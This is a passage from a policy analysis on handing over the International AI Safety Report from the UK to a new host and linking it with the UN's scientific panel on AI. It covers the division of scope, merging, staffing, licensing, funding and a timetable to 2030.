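Founders also need to know which report they are handing over. Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single organisation could produce everything governments wanted from an assessment. Including more countries slows the work, and covering more subjects leaves less room for each. Relying strictly on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest evidence. Letting scientists work alone protects the findings but gives governments less reason to act on them.

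Under the proposed division, governments and scientists would write a broad UN report together over several years, while independent academics at another organisation would write a yearly report on advanced AI. Governments might endorse the questions for the yearly report but would have little other say in it. The UN could draw on the academics' technical work, and the academics would gain political standing from their connection to the UN.

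The UN then created something quite different from the broad report in this plan.

| | UN report proposed in 2024 | UN Panel in 2026 | International AI Safety Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every few years | Yearly, with briefs | Yearly so far |
| Final text | Governments and scientists | 40 independent experts | The Chair |
| Subject | Many risks and benefits | Opportunities, risks and impacts in seven areas | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
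| Led by | Not specified | Bengio and Ressa | Bengio |

Both existing reports are yearly and experts control both texts, so two of the three main differences between the proposed reports have gone. The reports still differ in scope, but less than their titles suggest. Bengio and colleagues list eight risks on their contents page, including cyberattacks, manipulation, unreliability, job losses and threats to human autonomy. Nearly all of them fit within the UN report's seven areas, as listed in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The UN Panel's first brief was about loss of control, which has its own section in the specialist report.

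The specialist report is most distinctive in its coverage of risk management, with about 50 pages on safeguards, monitoring and models whose weights anyone can download. The UN report has to cover risk management, governance and reliability in just one of its seven areas.

The 2026 arrangement also leaves one of the proposed jobs undone, because governments did not help write either existing report, and so neither gives them the shared ownership that Pouget and colleagues wanted from the UN. The Global Dialogue may provide some of that ownership. Its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments could use the Panel's findings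 in those consultations without negotiating the wording of its report.

### Whether to keep two reports or merge them

Technical depth is a good reason to keep two reports. A group that writes only about advanced AI can spend a chapter on a disputed test, while the UN Panel must also cover farming, schools and culture. Oweke notes that the Panel's briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports, so a brief cannot fully replace a specialist chapter.

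A second report could also catch mistakes in the first. It is a weak check now, because Bengio leads both and the UN Panel relied on the specialist report's synthesis. If both reports overlooked the same study, their agreement would mislead readers. The specialist report should therefore have a chair who does not sit on the UN Panel, starting no later than the new host's first edition.

Having two reports also protects against political failure. If a funding cut in London stopped the specialist report, or a hostile vote in New York stopped the UN's, the other could still appear. If each report had a one-in-ten chance of missing a given year and the causes were unrelated, both would miss the same year only once in a hundred years on average. A shared chair or a common donor would make a double failure more likely.

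One argument for merging the two efforts is that both want the same few experts on AI agents, cybersecurity and testing. Merging would also save about $4.5 million a year if the UN took on nine staff (five scientific officers and four for evidence and review) instead of funding a separate office of 15. The nine would cost about $2.2 million a year, including a 13 per cent host fee.

Having two reports may also confuse readers. In 2025 the British government presented its report as the first comprehensive, shared scientific understanding of advanced AI. Seventeen months later the UN (2026) introduced its own as "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. An official looking for the authoritative scientific report will find two with Bengio's name on them. If they disagree, a company can quote the one that better suits its interests.

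On balance, governments should keep both reports at least until the specialist report is established at its new host organisation. Merging them now would save $4.5 million but leave all the work to a UN Panel whose mandate comes up for review in September 2027. That saving is small compared with the harm of having no current assessment. The specialist report could reduce duplication by leaving coverage of job losses to the Panel.

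Merging the two reports would make more sense later if the UN Panel had a secure budget and strong technical staff. Independent reviewers could then compare the reports two years in a row and list the important findings that appeared only in the specialist report. If the list was short in both years, governments should merge the reports.

### Linking the reports without tying them together

Pouget and colleagues suggested a memorandum of understanding under which the UN would publicly request the specialist report each year as evidence for its own report. This would give the specialists standing without giving the UN control. The UN Secretariat would probably have to sign, because the Panel does not appear to be a legal entity. The memorandum should therefore state that neither report will be delayed for the other, that neither team has to match its findings to the other's, and that both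 reports will continue if the memorandum ends.

When the two reports reach different conclusions, each should include the reasons. For example, the specialists might consider a safeguard reliable because it passed laboratory tests, while the UN Panel doubts it because it has failed in use. A joint one-page note could set out the evidence behind each judgement without changing either finding.

Observer seats would keep each group informed of the other's plans. The UN already has a representative on the specialist report's advisory panel, but the specialist report's main link to the Panel is Bengio. Once someone else chairs the specialist report, its team will need its own seat at the Panel's meetings. Observers should be allowed to speak but not vote, and should see unpublished findings only on the same terms as ordinary reviewers. They could also tell each other about planned updates, so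 that the two teams don't write about the same incident at the same time.

The secretariats could save many hours of checking by sharing their evidence files on sources. But if both teams used only the shared file, a study missing from it would be missing from both reports. Each team should therefore search the literature separately first and decide for itself how much weight a source deserves. Pouget and colleagues also warned that some countries might reject a UN report that relied too heavily on one outside source.

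Staggering the two reports' publication dates would help most. If the specialist report came out every February, the UN Panel would have about three months to use it before a Dialogue in May, or five before one in July. The UN report would then appear while the specialists were drafting their next edition, so they could respond to it. Without a new edition, the latest full specialist report will be 15 months old when the Dialogue opens on 3 May 2027.

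Formal links are useful but not essential. Pouget and colleagues point to the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned. The review influenced the UN's work without any formal arrangement because it was good and relevant.

### What Britain has to hand over

The 14 secretariat staff matter most in the handover, since they know why earlier editions took the form they did. Those in London work for the British government, so a new host can't simply take over their contracts. It could offer some permanent jobs and others a secondment of a year or two, though not in the head, legal or review posts. Once Britain announces an end date, staff will start looking for other work. A bonus of three months' pay for everyone who stays to the end would cost at most about $770,000, based on the new office's average of $220,000 a post.

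Published reports are easy to transfer. The Crown owns the 2026 edition but released it under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they acknowledge the source. The licence does not cover unpublished drafts, personal data or official logos. British law on public records will probably keep the original files in Britain, so the UK and the new host should agree that the host will receive a complete copy, including lists of rejected sources.

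Reviewers' comments need more care, because people may have criticised a draft on the understanding that only the British team would see their names. The secretariat should ask past reviewers for permission to pass on their comments, and it should remove the names of those who refuse. Invitations to review future editions can include this permission. The new wording should be ready by September 2027, when reviewers would start work on an edition due in February 2028.

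The new host can invite the companies that reviewed the 2026 report, but it cannot take over the AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models, which depends on the institute's own relationships with developers. British staff should introduce their successors to each company in person. The new host will also need its own confidentiality agreements. The institute could remain a trusted intermediary for test results.

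Governments and researchers already cite the report by name, so Britain should transfer any rights in the name and promise not to publish a rival under the same title. The founders also need to find out who registered the domain of the report's website and move it to the assessment body. The contact address printed in the 2026 edition belongs to the abolished ministry. Messages to it should reach the new office for several years.

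Both offices would need money during an overlap. If all 15 new staff started six months before Britain finished handing over, their salaries for that period would cost $1.65 million, or about $1.9 million with the host fee. Britain could continue as a donor afterwards. With its share limited to 30 per cent for the first three years, it could cover about $2 million of a yearly budget of $6.78 million, and the founders would have to find the remaining $4.7 million elsewhere.

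### A calendar to February 2030

The first deadline is 20 December 2026, two weeks away. The report has preceded every AI summit since Seoul, and the next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, Switzerland's communications office. The second full edition took about seven months to write, review and produce. If work on a third has not started, it is already too late to repeat that schedule before Geneva. The shorter interim edition took about six months, so a report of that kind is still possible if the writers start by the deadline. If they start later, there might be no specialist report in 2027.

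For later editions, the calendar below assumes a reporting year from March to February, twelve months for talks with hosts, six months for hiring and six months of overlap.

| Latest date | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2026 | Start a short 2027 edition, unless one is under way | Britain and the Chair |
| 1 March 2027 | Commission the February 2028 edition and open talks with hosts | Britain, with other governments |
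| 3 May 2027 | Have a draft memorandum ready for the Global Dialogue | The Chair and the UN |
| 1 June 2027 | Ask governments for money | Founders |
| September 2027 | Settle the Panel's future and its rules on reappointment | General Assembly |
| 29 February 2028 | Sign the hosting agreement | Founders and host |
| 1 March 2028 | Commission the February 2029 edition and advertise the new posts | Britain and the host |
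| 23 July 2028 | Open the call for new UN Panel members | Secretary-General |
| 1 September 2028 | New secretariat starts work alongside the British one | Host |
| 10 December 2028 | Choose the next UN Panel | General Assembly |
| 1 March 2029 | New secretariat takes over and starts the February 2030 edition | Host |

Fundraising has to start 15 months before the new staff do, to allow for governments' budget cycles. The Geneva summit comes three weeks too late for the first request for funding, but would be a good place to announce pledges.

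The memorandum should be ready by the May Dialogue so that governments can discuss it before they review the Global Digital Compact in September. If the review begins without an agreed division of work, a government that wants to save money could argue that the two reports duplicate each other and propose ending one.

The dates for choosing the next UN Panel are based on the first round. The Secretary-General's call opened 140 days before the General Assembly appointed the members, who published their Preliminary Report 139 days after their appointment. The first members' terms end on 11 February 2029. If the Dialogue continues and meets in early May again that year, members appointed in February would have less than 12 weeks to produce a report. Choosing them by 10 December 2028 would let them prepare before their terms begin and give them as much time as the first Panel had.

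A weakness of this calendar is that the new secretariat would begin its first year of working alone just after the UN Panel's membership changed. The handover overlap reduces this risk, because the new staff would already have taken one edition through review and release, and the new Panel members would have a recent specialist report to start from. The General Assembly could reduce the risk further at the September 2027 review by letting some current members stay beyond 2029.

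If the talks run late, the founders can give up the overlap and sign the hosting agreement as late as 31 August 2028. If they signed after that, the new host could not hire its staff before work on the February 2030 edition began, and Britain would have to produce that edition too. Britain should promise now to produce it if needed, because a host that knows the current secretariat will close on a fixed day can hold out for better terms.
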